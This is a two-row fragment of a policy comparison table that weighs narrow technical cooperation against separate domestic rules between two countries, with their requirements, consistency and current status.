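| Narrow technical cooperation | Low, with agreed definitions of the risks | Low | Could begin through the existing dialogue |
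| Separate domestic rules | None | High within each country, low between them | Partly in force, with large gaps in both countries |
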